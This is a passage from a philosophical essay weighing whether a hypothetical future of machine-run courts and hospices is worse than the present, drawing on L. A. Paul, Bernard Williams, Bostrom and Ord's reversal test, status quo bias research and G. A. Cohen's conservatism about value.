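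Present people would also have to guess the scores later people would give. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone with a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say they love it and that nobody can understand it beforehand. The person can't know what it would be like, or tell whether the friends love it because it is good or because the bite changed what they care about. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes their core preferences or sense of who they are. She argues that people can't choose such experiences rationally by imagining how good the results would be for them, and suggests they instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like.

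That suggestion is of little use for choosing between K and M, because present people would be arranging for others to make the discovery. But Paul's difficulty is also less serious here, since it arises mainly for people who want to decide based on what their own lives will be like. Someone can give weight to another person's values without being able to imagine holding them, as parents sometimes do when an adult child converts to a religion they find baffling.

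The inhabitants of M may not agree on a score, either. *The Value Change Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that realistic models of human values treat them as malleable. People in M's first decades, who remembered juries, might score it 4, and their great-grandchildren might score it 9. Using only the great-grandchildren's score would favour generations that had never known anything else.

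Someone also has to choose w. The inhabitants of M might want to set it at 0, and a committed defender of juries might want to set it at 1. People choosing today can only set it by what they now think they owe to others. In this sense they can't avoid relying on present values, as opponents of the sceptic's third premise point out. But this doesn't commit them to a w of 1, because many people today believe they should respect values they don't share.

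### Putting two value systems on one scale

The calculation treats a 9 from the inhabitants of M as one point better than an 8 from people with present values. That makes sense only if a point means the same thing to both groups.

Decision theorists usually build a scale of value from people's choices between gambles. If someone is indifferent between getting B for certain and an even chance of A or C, then B lies halfway between A and C on that person's scale. Such choices show the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, but they don't fix the zero point or the size of the unit, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. We could double every score the inhabitants of M give and still describe their preferences correctly. M would then score 18 by their values, and K would win only if w were greater than 2/3. More generally, if M scores x by its inhabitants' values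 and x is more than 8, K wins only if w is greater than (x − 8)/(x − 3). If x is 8 or less, K wins at any weight above 0.

One seemingly fair proposal is to score futures on the same range for every value system, with 10 for the best possible future and 0 for the worst. But this treats people who care passionately about the difference between futures the same as people who think nearly all of them are fine. The scores also depend on which futures are on the list. If someone thinks of a future that the inhabitants of M would like even more than their own, M's score has to fall, although M itself has not changed.

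Another proposal is to find something both groups value equally and use it as the unit. An hour of severe pain may be a poor unit, because the hospices control pain so well that many people in M may never have felt any. Some present people also think no amount of pain relief could make up for denying a defendant a human judge, so no number of hours could express their objection.

Economists have argued about a similar problem since the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins denied that any observation could show that one person was more satisfied than another. He thought such comparisons rest on value judgements. John Harsanyi later replied that people make them all the time by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes, and that they can do this because human psychology is much the same everywhere. His argument is weaker when applied to people three centuries away, whose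 psychology may have changed. The scores for K and M also represent how good people judge a future to be, not just how satisfied they are, and someone can judge a future excellent without feeling much about it.

If there is no common scale, the figure of 1/6 has no meaning, but some comparisons are still possible. Suppose the people of M could add a human appeals board that made their courts better by both their own values and present ones. The change would be an improvement at any weight and on any scale. So would giving relatives a larger part in the hospices' care, if the inhabitants would welcome it. We can therefore use a mixture without a common scale to find ways of improving M, but not to judge whether M is better than K.

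### Refusing to score

Williams's relativism of distance avoids the need for a common scale by giving up the comparison. *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance* (Fricker, 2010) contrasts it with ordinary relativism, which requires people to judge that each society's values are right for that society. Williams's version instead identifies judgements that people need not make. Someone who accepts it doesn't have to say that machine courts are right for the people who live under them, and can decline to call that society's outlook right or wrong.

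Williams calls a confrontation between two outlooks real if some group has both as real options at the time, and notional if at least one is not. An outlook is a real option for people who already hold it or could go over to it. According to *Is Bernard Williams' Distance Relativism Really Defeated by Heidi Hurd's Attack* (Porto Macedo, 2020), Williams's original paper of 1974–75 held that people can go over to an outlook only if they can live within it without losing their hold on reality and can justify the move rationally.

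Williams adds that one society's way of life can be a real option for members of another even when the reverse is not true. Modern technological life has become a real option for members of some traditional societies, although their way of life is not a real option for us. Similarly, present people might be unable to live as the people of the machine courts do, while those people could perhaps bring back juries.

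A notional confrontation is not enough by itself to rule out judgement. Nobody can now live as a believer in phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning materials released, but Williams still says the theory is false. He therefore needs a further reason to treat ethical outlooks differently. His reason is that judging a remote outlook, such as a samurai's, has too little connection with our own concerns to have any point, since it would not help anyone decide how to live.

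Critics have attacked both the line Williams draws and his reason for drawing it. Fricker argues that few past outlooks count as real options by his definition. A group of modern people could not sincerely adopt Victorian attitudes to women's votes and bare ankles, yet Williams doesn't rule out judging the Victorians. Some present-day cultures are just as hard to join, although he says that all confrontations between cultures today must be real. Fricker also asks why being entitled to judge an outlook should depend on being able to convert to it. Heysse (2010), in *Bernard Williams on the History of Ethical Views and Practices*, suggests that confrontations between living cultures are real because the people involved have to share a planet, whether or not either group could join the other.

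Fricker later gave a better reason for Williams's idea. In *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), a lecture she published as *Bernard Williams as a Philosopher of Ethical Freedom*, she argues that his idea depends on conversation. People work out what they value partly by talking with others or imagining that they do. A distant society is beyond appraisal when an imagined conversation with it could no longer help us decide how to live. If she is right, the machine courts may not be distant at all. People today can find out what they want from a judge by imagining what the courts' supporters would say about wrongful convictions and how a defender of juries would reply.

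### Whether responsibility for the future makes the confrontation real

Williams discusses future societies only briefly. He calls them the one case in which a confrontation can be purely notional while we still have some responsibility for the other set of values. We have that responsibility at least because we can try, or refuse to try, to fix our own values in later generations. He still thinks people should hold back from shaping later values, just as they should from judging past ones. So he had already considered our influence on the future and did not think it made the confrontation real.

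On his definition, he is right. Causing other people to live a certain way is different from being able to live that way oneself. If people today left every verdict to today's software and trusted it as the people in the example trust their machines, they would be deceiving themselves about what it can do. The outlook is therefore not a real option for them now.

But Williams also says that whether an outlook is a real option depends partly on whether people could change their situation. No one today can become a samurai, but present people and their descendants could build better machines. If machine courts ever replace human ones, some generation will probably have both judges who still know how to weigh testimony and machines that do it better. That generation will have to choose between them, and the confrontation will then be real. If each generation hands over only slightly more than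 the last, perhaps none will face the whole choice at once. Parfit's continuity works like this, since a chain of strong links can connect two selves who have almost nothing in common. Even so, each step would involve a real confrontation between people who wanted to take it and people who didn't.

Our influence is a stronger objection to Williams's reason for withholding judgement. Judging a samurai has no point because nobody can do anything for the people he killed. Judging the machine courts could affect which research governments pay for, whether courts keep training human judges, and what records they keep. These are present concerns, so the judgement has a point even if the confrontation remains notional. Williams could answer that people can make these decisions by asking only what will keep later generations free to inquire and choose. But they would still have to decide how much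 that freedom matters compared with, say, fewer wrongful convictions, and that is a judgement about which futures are better.

Heysse reports another objection, which Jack Meiland and Susan Mendus raised about the past. They ask why we should suspend judgement on a past way of life when Williams agrees that we must judge the same way of life if it survives into the present. The same question applies to the future. If a government proposed the machine courts of the example for next year, Williams would expect people to judge them. It is hard to see why people should suspend judgement on the same courts just because they will open in three hundred years.

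Refusing to score also leads to a very implausible result in the worst cases. A future society might have a whole outlook as remote from ours as a Bronze Age chief's, and torture a tenth of its children for reasons we can't make sense of. Someone who won't call this future worse than K has no direct reason to prevent it. Williams's possible exception for justice may help, if it covers future societies as well as past ones. He also thinks it reasonable to ask whether people accept the justification for a social order merely because that order has power over them. But each use of the exception allows more of the judgement that the relativism of distance was supposed to rule out.

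Some of Williams's caution survives these objections. He argues elsewhere that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what they already care about. His example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Benjamin Britten opera, whose military family insists that honour gives him a reason to join the army. Williams thinks the family is bluffing if Owen has made no mistake and still doesn't care about that kind of honour. People today could be right that M is worse by their own values, and still be bluffing if they told M's inhabitants, "You have a reason to bring back juries."

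Fricker would also keep some of the caution, but only about blame. She thinks we shouldn't blame people for failing to have a moral thought that was out of reach in their time and place, though we may still judge what they did, and even feel disappointed in them. People who grew up three centuries after the last jury trial might have this excuse, but it wouldn't apply to the generation that still had both kinds of court and had heard the arguments for keeping the human ones.

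## Status quo bias and the reversal test

A generation that had both kinds of court, and had heard the case for each, would be well placed to judge which is better. Its judgement would be much less reliable if its members simply preferred the courts they grew up with. People who favour human verdicts today grew up with nothing else, so the sceptic can say that their preference comes from familiarity and gives no reason to trust the present view over a later one.

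*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Many people who favour the present state are not biased in this sense. Someone may want to keep human juries because appeal courts can correct their mistakes, and this reason would be just as good if juries were a new proposal. A biased person favours juries because we already have them, and would have favoured machines if machines had come first.

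People can also be fond of something familiar without making a mistake. Bostrom and Ord set such fondness aside because someone making an ethical judgement has to work out which outcome is better, regardless of which one they like. Other people's feelings still count, since distress at a change is one of its consequences.

### Evidence for the bias

In one experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large Swiss chocolate bar for filling in a questionnaire, then offered everyone a swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had, although roughly half should have received the reward they liked less. But students may have grown fond of their mugs, which would not be irrational.

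Fondness is a less likely explanation when the choice is imaginary. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) asked people how they would invest an inheritance. An option became much more popular when the researchers said that a significant part of the money was already invested in it, even though they also said that switching would cost almost nothing. Xiao and colleagues (2021) repeated several of the original tasks online and found broadly the same pattern.

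Bostrom and Ord also cite a 1991 study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. The researchers offered customers six combinations of reliability and price, including their current one. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers had. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. Some customers may have had good reasons to keep what they had, because a household used to power cuts may already own a generator. But practical reasons alone probably don't explain such a large difference between the groups.

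Car insurance gives similar evidence from outside the laboratory. In the early 1990s, New Jersey and Pennsylvania let drivers choose between an expensive policy with a full right to sue and a cheaper one with a limited right. About 20 per cent of drivers switched from the default in New Jersey, where it was the cheaper policy, and about 25 per cent did in Pennsylvania, where it was the expensive one. Most drivers therefore kept whichever policy was their state's default, though some may never have read the form.

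The bias seems to arise partly because people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. When told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent chose the same programme when told that 400 people would die. Nearly every change brings both losses and gains, so someone who gives losses extra weight will tend to prefer no change. A reader who thinks of the machine courts as the loss of the jury may therefore judge them more harshly than one who thinks of the innocent people they acquit.

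Philosophers have looked for status quo bias in their own thought experiments. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and expected most people to refuse to plug in. Many philosophers conclude that people care about more than how their lives feel. Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the case by asking students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing specific about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. Half chose to stay when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 87 per cent when told that they were in a maximum-security prison. If contact with reality were what mattered most, nearly everyone should have left for Monaco. But leaving would also mean losing every friend they thought they had, which can be a good reason to stay.

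In a study by Dan Weijers, 84 per cent of participants refused Nozick's original machine. To try to remove the status quo altogether, Weijers also described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and asked which the stranger should choose for the rest of his life. Responses were almost evenly divided. This suggests that familiarity explains much of the usual refusal, although people may also judge differently when they choose for somebody else.

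Kay, Gaucher and colleagues (2009) ran the experiments most relevant to the question of roles, reported in *Inequality, discrimination, and the power of the status quo*. They strengthened some participants' wish to see their society's institutions as legitimate. Those participants were then more inclined to regard existing arrangements, including the small number of women in politics and business, as the way things should be.

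Friesen, in *Women and (dis)interest in government*, told 64 women students that there were either many or few women in federal politics. Among those with a heightened wish to justify the system, women who read that there were many showed more egalitarian attitudes than participants in the other conditions. They favoured equality more when they thought it already existed. Friesen was one of Kay's co-authors, so this is not an independent replication. An even split would also put only 16 women in each of the four conditions. The results give little idea of how strong the effect is, or whether it would extend to roles that machines hold.

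Status quo bias could affect the people in the example as much as it affects people now. The sceptic can therefore use it to show that people today may be wrong about human judges, but not that people three centuries from now will be better able to decide the question.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord developed the reversal test to detect the bias in a particular judgement. They developed it for the debate about raising human intelligence. Many people oppose raising it, even assuming the method would be medically safe. The test has four steps.

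1. Someone thinks that changing a certain quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask them about changing it in the opposite direction.
3. If they think that would also be bad, they have to explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters.
4. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The argument for the test is probabilistic. A quantity such as average intelligence can take many values, and at most of them a small change in one direction or the other would make things better. The exceptions are the few values, called local optima, where a small change in either direction would make things worse, and the present value is unlikely to be one of them. For instance, if a quantity could take any whole percentage from 0 to 100, and each was equally likely to be the best, the chance that the present one was best would be about 1 per cent.

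Bostrom and Ord apply the test to *Beyond Therapy*, a report by a US presidential council on bioethics. The council worried that much longer lives might be worth less, but said it would not want to shorten present lives either. It also denied that the present lifespan was ideal, and did not explain why a change in either direction would be unwelcome. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to whatever children they get. He may pass the test, because he seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children.

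People can also have a good reason not to want a change in either direction. Making everybody four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit. So someone who wants to leave average height alone can give the explanation that the reversal test requires.

### Taking tasks back from machines

For roles, the quantity could be the share of important decisions that people make. Anyone who objects to the machine courts thinks it would be bad to lower this share to zero in criminal justice. The opposite change would be for people to take back decisions that machines already make. Implanted defibrillators decide when to shock a patient's heart, software blocks suspicious card payments, and automatic systems stop trains that pass a red signal. Few people would want a human to make each of these decisions.

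Someone who opposes any further automation but would not reverse any of it has to explain why the share of roles held by people should be exactly what it is in 2026. The share was higher in 1980, and they might have defended it just as firmly then. If so, their judgement seems to depend on whatever the share is at the time.

Others pass the test easily. Someone who wants judges to stop using software that predicts reoffending wants people to do more of the courts' work than they do now. Many of the Americans who told Pew that AI should play no role in governing would presumably want officials to give up any AI they already use. These people may be wrong, but not because of status quo bias.

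Most people probably want to raise people's share of some roles and lower it in others, so it makes sense to apply the test to one role at a time. But people already give all verdicts in ordinary criminal trials, so their share of verdicts cannot rise. The argument from coincidence doesn't work at such a limit. Residents of a town with no arsenic in its water cannot reduce the amount further, and nobody would suspect them of bias for wanting to keep it at zero. Similarly, if every additional human verdict is better than a machine verdict, the best share is 100 per cent, and it is no coincidence that this is also the present share.

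We could test defenders of juries on a different quantity, the number of cases juries decide. In England and Wales, magistrates' courts deal with more than nine in ten criminal cases without a jury. We can ask someone who thinks fewer jury trials would be bad whether every shoplifter should have one. They can sensibly say no, because jury trials are slow and expensive and a shoplifter has less to lose than an accused murderer. But they then accept that practical advantages can outweigh the value of a jury, and they have to explain why fewer wrongful convictions would not outweigh it in the example.

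The size of the change matters too. Bostrom and Ord note that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. Suppose people now make 95 per cent of important decisions and the best share is 60 per cent, and let the score for any share h be

10,000 − (h − 60)²

| Share of important decisions people make | Score |
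|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 8,400 |
| 95 per cent (now) | 8,775 |
| 90 per cent | 9,100 |
| 60 per cent | 10,000 |
| 0 per cent | 6,400 |

With these invented figures, somebody who opposes both full automation and a return to 100 per cent is right about both, although the present share is far from the best. They would be wrong only if they also opposed a modest reduction to 90 per cent. So people can object to a future in which machines decide everything without believing that the present balance is ideal.

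### A double reversal in the courts

An opponent of change may admit that the status quo isn't the best option, but say that changing it would be too disruptive or risky. Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant to answer this objection. In their story, a chemical gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists offer a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to offset the damage, and it seems right to use it. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, so people will become cleverer than they were at the start. It would be absurd to add more of the chemical to the water to prevent this. But if it is good to let people become cleverer now, it seems it would have been good to use the therapy even if nobody had been poisoned.

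The general test runs as follows.

1. Someone thinks that raising a quantity and lowering it would both be bad.
2. Imagine that a natural cause is about to move the quantity in one direction. Ask whether it would be good to cancel out the movement.
3. If so, imagine that the natural cause later disappears. Ask whether it would be good to undo the earlier intervention.
4. If not, there is a strong initial case for making that intervention even without the natural cause.

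The test uses two meanings of "status quo". People who cancel out the change preserve the present level, and people who later decline to act preserve whatever happens by default. If someone switches from one to the other, it is harder to believe they are defending a principle.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, knew of no philosopher who had applied this more complicated test in print. To apply it to machine verdicts, we need a natural cause that raises the human share, meaning the percentage of cases that people decide. Suppose people decide 90 per cent of a country's criminal cases and software decides the rest, which are all speeding and fare-dodging cases. A solar storm destroys the software's data centre, and repairs will take ten years. Magistrates could take on the extra cases, raising the human share to 100 per cent,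 but the government instead gives an equal number of shoplifting cases to a different machine, so the share stays at 90. Ten years later the old software returns, and the human share will fall to 80 per cent unless magistrates take back the shoplifting cases.

Someone who approved of the emergency measure, and would now leave it in place, has to explain why it would have been wrong to automate shoplifting cases before the storm. But a person who thinks verdicts belong to people can object at either stage. They may say that magistrates should have decided every case after the storm, even if defendants had to wait longer, because they see nothing wrong with people deciding a larger share of cases. Or they may accept the machine as emergency cover and want the magistrates back as soon as possible, which is reasonable in a way that wanting poison in the water is not.

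People who would leave the machine in place may still be right to oppose installing it before the storm. Suppose human shoplifting verdicts are worth 10 points and machine verdicts 9, and training new magistrates after ten years without them would subtract 3 points. Leaving the machine in place then gives 9 points, while going back gives 7. But before the storm the country already had its magistrates, so replacing them would have meant exchanging 10 points for 9. Bostrom and Ord say that a judgement against undoing the intervention already takes transition costs into account. In this case, however, those costs count against machines before the storm and in favour of them afterwards. Christian Weidemann (2009) similarly objects that the double test can confuse matters, because the practical question may be whether the benefits of a change justify its transition costs.

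### Reasons for leaving things as they are

Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to justify opposing a change in either direction, and argue that none of them works against raising intelligence. Some are stronger when applied to which roles should belong to people, though not always over centuries.

One possible reason to leave a trait unchanged is that evolution may already have found its best value. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to the best for human beings, because natural selection would have removed much worse ones. Bostrom and Ord think this argument works only if the trait does the same job now as it did for our distant ancestors, changing it has the same drawbacks as it did then, evolution had time to find the best value, and what helped people reproduce also makes their lives go well. A taste for sugar fails these conditions because it was useful when food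 was scarce and now causes obesity.

Among roles, the argument is most convincing for raising children. Infants evolved to depend on human carers, and their basic needs will probably not change much in three centuries unless people alter human biology. But this shows only that infants need what human carers have provided, and a machine might learn to provide some of it. The argument is weak for the hospices, because natural selection has little to do with whether people die comfortably. It is also weak for courts, because although the long trial and error behind legal systems may have removed some bad ways of using human judges, that process never included machine judges.

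The argument from transition costs is that a change may not be worth the trouble. The United States might be better off with metric units and still have reason not to switch. Bostrom and Ord reply that people bear transition costs once, while the benefits of a good change are permanent. Suppose the burden of switching to machine courts equalled 40 years of their benefits. The switch would not look worthwhile to a government planning for the next decade, but after 300 years the benefits would total more than seven times the burden. The people in the example made the switch long ago, so the burden of switching gives us no reason to call their situation worse than ours.

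Some harms that seem to belong only to the transition are permanent, however. Retraining court staff is a temporary expense, but if a society forgets how to judge testimony and can't easily relearn it, that loss may last as long as the machines do. The reply that transition costs occur only once therefore doesn't answer an objection to the example based on lost skill.

Risk can also be a reason to avoid change when the possible gains are small and the possible losses are large. Bostrom and Ord point out that change can bring unexpected benefits too, so uncertainty is a reason to keep things as they are only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to our level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or science. Clarke doubts that the change would have made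 them happier, though it would probably have helped them live longer. He cites evidence that people in pre-industrial groups are at least as happy as those in industrial societies.

Clarke also separates the harmful side effects of a successful change from the harm that a failed attempt could do. The courts in the example are assumed to work, so someone who objects to them can appeal only to side effects, such as lost skill. A government deciding whether to build such courts would also have to consider failure. A single flaw in a machine could affect every court at once, whereas thousands of human judges make different mistakes.

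Unlike transition costs, this kind of risk builds up over time. If such a flaw had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, to use an invented figure, the chance of at least one disaster in 300 years would be about 26 per cent. But human courts carry risks too, and anyone who relies on this argument has to compare the two sets of risks.

The last of the four comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that what matters is benefiting people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. On this view, there may be no moral reason to create people whose lives will be better than ours. Bostrom and Ord answer that present people could still benefit from becoming cleverer or having cleverer children.

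Over three centuries, the view supports neither side. The people in the example probably owe their existence to the history that produced the machine courts, so on this view the courts neither harm nor benefit most of them. A defender of the courts could not count the reduction in wrongful convictions as a benefit to those people, and an opponent could not count the lack of a human judge as a harm.

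All four arguments concern consequences. Bostrom and Ord say that their tests cannot fully deal with moral constraints, such as a right that people must not violate even to produce a better result. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's objection to machine juries seems to be of this kind, because they think a defendant has a right to be judged by someone who could also stand trial. The tests can expose bias in a claim that machine courts would make society worse overall, but they can do little to settle whether defendants have that right.

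### Dials and thresholds

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, rejects the whole approach, accusing Bostrom and Ord of offering a false choice between believing that human nature is already perfect and supporting its enhancement. In his view, they treat a person as a set of separate traits that engineers could increase one by one. Someone who opposes enhancement may instead think that people do well when their society lets them develop and use their abilities, and have no opinion about the ideal level of any trait.

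The complaint has some force against using the share of decisions as a measure. Suppose a court already gives its simplest cases to a machine and has just enough appeal judges to check the results. If it adds machine verdicts without adding judges, mistakes go uncorrected. If it cuts machine verdicts without cutting judges, some judges have nothing to do. Either change makes things worse, but adding both machine verdicts and judges might make things better. Institutions that have grown up together often fit each other, so it may be less of a coincidence than Bostrom and Ord suggest when small changes in either direction would make a present arrangement worse.

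But a society has time to redesign everything else over three centuries. Nordmann's complaint is therefore a better reason to be cautious about next year's reforms than to call the example bad. It does mean that anyone judging the example should consider its appeals, schools and families together, not just count how many decisions people make.

Nordmann would also object to spending so much effort on a distant future. He thinks debates about speculative technology distract from what is already happening, and would rather ask why people now should accept a particular promise about the future. He sees the present situation, though not ideal, as the only place from which anyone can start to judge. This fits with treating a present judgement as a starting point that can be revised. Someone can start from the view that verdicts belong to people without claiming that present courts are the best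 possible.

Another problem is that "belongs to people" may not refer to a quantity. Someone who thinks each defendant is owed a human judge does not have an ideal percentage of human-judged cases in mind. If a machine decides one case in a thousand, they think the defendant in that case has been wronged.

Others may think a society governs itself as long as people make enough of the important decisions to be able to take back the rest. Below that threshold people have lost control, and above it more human decisions add nothing. Someone with this view opposes a fall below the threshold but doesn't mind people making more decisions than they do now, so the reversal test does not apply to them. They can accept automatic brakes and card checks while rejecting machine rule.

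A threshold can still be a product of bias. If each generation puts it just beyond what machines already do, people are probably adjusting it to fit the technology. A person can check for this by saying in advance which conditions would put a society below the threshold, such as having nobody left who can overrule the machines, and then applying those conditions to present institutions. If a system they already accept meets those conditions, they must either give up the threshold or object to that system.

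### Who has to give a reason

In Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, people who oppose change in both directions have to justify their position. Nordmann thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Those who warned about global warming had to produce evidence before they could expect anyone to act, and he thinks those who ask society to prepare for a speculative technology should have to do the same. He compares the test with the demand that biologists either prove evolution beyond all doubt or accept creationism as an equally good theory. Clarke replies that creationists are trying to avoid overwhelming evidence, and that there is no comparable evidence in favour of opposing enhancement.

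Clarke also argues that the test applies in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise, that they overlook one way of meeting the burden, and that their description of the burden needs clarifying. Their treatment of transition costs supports the last point. As worded, the test requires opponents to explain why no change to the quantity could improve our position. But Bostrom and Ord also accept that opponents can justify keeping the present value by showing that the transition costs of moving to a better one would be too high. Opponents therefore have to give a good reason for their judgement, but they don't have to show that the present value is best.

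Other philosophers doubt that anyone should carry a special burden of proof. *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place (2008)* argues that one-sided burdens belong mainly to settings such as courtrooms and formal debates, and that in ordinary reasoning everyone should support their own claims. In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) examines rules that assign the burden by the form of a claim, how strongly people believe it, or the consequences of error, and finds that none of them helps.

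A weaker form of the reversal test can survive these doubts. Even if nobody has a special burden of proof, it would be a coincidence if the present value of a quantity were the best one, and a person who opposes every change but cannot say why is more likely to be biased. Their unease about the machine courts is then weaker evidence of a loss, because they would probably feel uneasy about harmless changes too. But defenders of the machine courts also need a reason, and the lower number of wrongful convictions is a good one.

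A judgement can fail the test and still be true. Someone who opposed leaded petrol in the 1920s only because it was new would have been biased but right, since lead damages children's brains. Even if a reader objects to machine verdicts only because they are used to human ones, the courts in the example may still lack something valuable. But the reader can't rely on the objection until they find a reason for it that doesn't depend on which courts came first.

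## Whether attachment to existing and human things is a reason

In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen argues that people can be right to favour a valuable thing because it already exists. If so, some of what looks like status quo bias in judgements about roles, such as favouring human courts because they already exist, may be a correct response to value.

### Cohen's case for keeping valuable things

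Cohen defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when people could replace it with something more valuable. Suppose a sculptor can make a slightly better statue, but only by destroying a fine one. Cohen thinks that anyone who happily makes the exchange values the first statue only for the beauty it contains.

Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the value it contains. Someone who values a thing as a particular cares about that very thing and would not accept an equally good substitute. Someone who values a thing personally cares about it because of their connection with it, as a family may care about a scratched table where they have eaten for thirty years. Particular value is supposed to give everyone a reason to preserve the thing, while personal value mainly gives a reason to the people with the connection. Cohen also thinks people should accept some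 things as given, because he finds the wish to master everything repugnant.

The principle covers institutions as well as objects. In *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass writes that Cohen thought his Oxford college, All Souls, could justifiably refuse some changes to its traditions even if they would bring it into line with modern research universities. A defender of juries could refuse slightly better machine courts for the same reason.

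But Cohen does not say how much better a replacement must be before people should accept it. *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes an earlier version of his paper in which he declines to weigh his principle against others. Suppose a country's human courts convict 1,000 innocent people a year. If machines would convict only 100, hardly anyone would keep the human courts out of respect for an old institution. The principle is more plausible if machines would convict 990, but keeping the human courts would still send ten more innocent people to prison every year, a harm that a college does not cause by keeping its traditions.

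### When favouring the status quo is rational

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) argues that if Cohen is right, status quo bias is sometimes rational. Unlike Bostrom and Ord, he uses "bias" neutrally, to mean a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, whether or not the preference is a mistake. His argument has four steps.

1. People have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even when they could replace them with things of equal or greater value.
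2. If so, they have reason to prefer outcomes in which those things survive.
3. This reason depends on the things already existing, so a preference based on it would change if something else existed instead.
4. A preference can therefore depend on the status quo and still be rational.

In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job would have reason to wish that the first ten had lived even if the later children were better in every way. Nebel thinks valuable objects and practices call for a similar loyalty.

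Nebel's conservative can answer the reversal test by saying that a change in either direction would destroy an existing thing of value. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons for a change may still be stronger.

The answer also doesn't support keeping everything familiar. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to make Britain drive on the right, changing the signs and everyone's habits without causing any accidents. Many people would see no reason to refuse, because driving on the left has no value of its own. If juries matter only because they produce accurate verdicts, they have no value of their own either, and nobody has a conservative reason to keep them once machines are more accurate. Anyone who uses Cohen's principle to defend juries must first show that juries are valuable for their own sake.

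Even then, the principle may not favour human judges in the distant future. Suppose, with invented figures, that before counting which institution they already have, people's reasons for choosing juries have a strength of 100 and their reasons for choosing machine courts have a strength of 103. Suppose also that an institution's existence adds 5 to the reasons for keeping it.

| | Juries | Machine courts |
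|---|---|---|
| Leaving aside which exists | 100 | 103 |
| For people who have juries | 105 | 103 |
| For people who have machine courts | 100 | 108 |

Cohen's principle implies that people who have juries should keep them and people who have machine courts should keep those, even if the two groups agree about everything else. Nebel thinks such preferences need not be inconsistent, since nobody holds both at once. This helps to defend someone who favours juries today against the charge of irrationality. But in the example the machine courts have existed for centuries, so if they have any value of their own, the principle favours keeping them.

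Nebel also warns that people can use the principle to excuse ordinary bias, especially where the status quo involves injustice. He believes that in most cases injustice and harm matter more than preserving valuable things. Convicting an innocent person is an injustice, so by his standard reducing wrongful convictions would probably matter more than keeping the jury.

### Whether the principle is only the bias in another form

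The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that Cohen's principle is status quo bias turned into a theory. If people have an irrational tendency to favour what exists, that tendency would also make the principle feel true. Nebel's argument can't rebut this objection, because he argues only that some status quo bias is rational if the principle is correct. The principle needs support from cases where bias is an unlikely explanation. Job's children are such a case, but they are people, and extending the same loyalty to courts requires a further argument.

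Cohen's own argument for the extension has a gap. He says people should care about valuable things and not just the value in them. Quigley (2024) reports in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that the philosopher Samuel Scheffler replied with the example of Jill, a painter who cares about making new works but has no particular interest in preserving old ones. She might even destroy one of her paintings to make another that she knows will be worse. Jill isn't trying to maximise beauty in the world, but she isn't a conservative either.

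Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, adds that people often have no reason to preserve something valuable. Nobody needs to save a lovely sandcastle from the tide, and someone enjoying a pleasant sensation has no reason to refuse a more pleasant one. He also thinks Cohen's principle gives the wrong result after a loss. If All Souls had just become a Christian rock label, Cohen would surely want the old college back. But Cohen's principle would give some reason to preserve the label, if it had value of its own, and no reason to restore the college.

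Sass notes that consequentialists, who judge actions by the total value of their results, can say that many of Cohen's examples need no special principle. A building's history can add to its value, so an old building may be worth more overall than a convenient new one. On this view, a defender of juries should argue that their long history makes them better than the machines. Readers can test this more ordinary claim by asking whether eight centuries of history are worth the extra wrongful convictions. Sass partly agrees with Cohen. He argues that people sometimes have stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than their value would suggest, perhaps out of respect for their heritage.

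### Three reasons to preserve, and how long they last

Philosophers who share Cohen's intuition disagree about what justifies it, and which justification is right matters a great deal for the distant future. Cohen thinks the value of the thing is enough. To test this, Quigley discusses a pair of "mirrored histories" from the philosopher O'Brien. In one, a valuable thing has always existed until something destroys it at a certain moment. In the other, the same thing begins at that moment and exists forever. Someone who prefers the second history for reasons other than wanting the thing around may think that destruction is bad in itself.

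In one possible history of the courts, people judge crimes for a thousand years and then machines do so for a thousand years; in another, the machines come first. If the first history is worse only because it includes the end of the jury, Cohen's principle gives a reason to regret what happened in the example. Quigley doubts that we have a strong intuition that the first is worse, and someone could sensibly say that the two histories are equally good.

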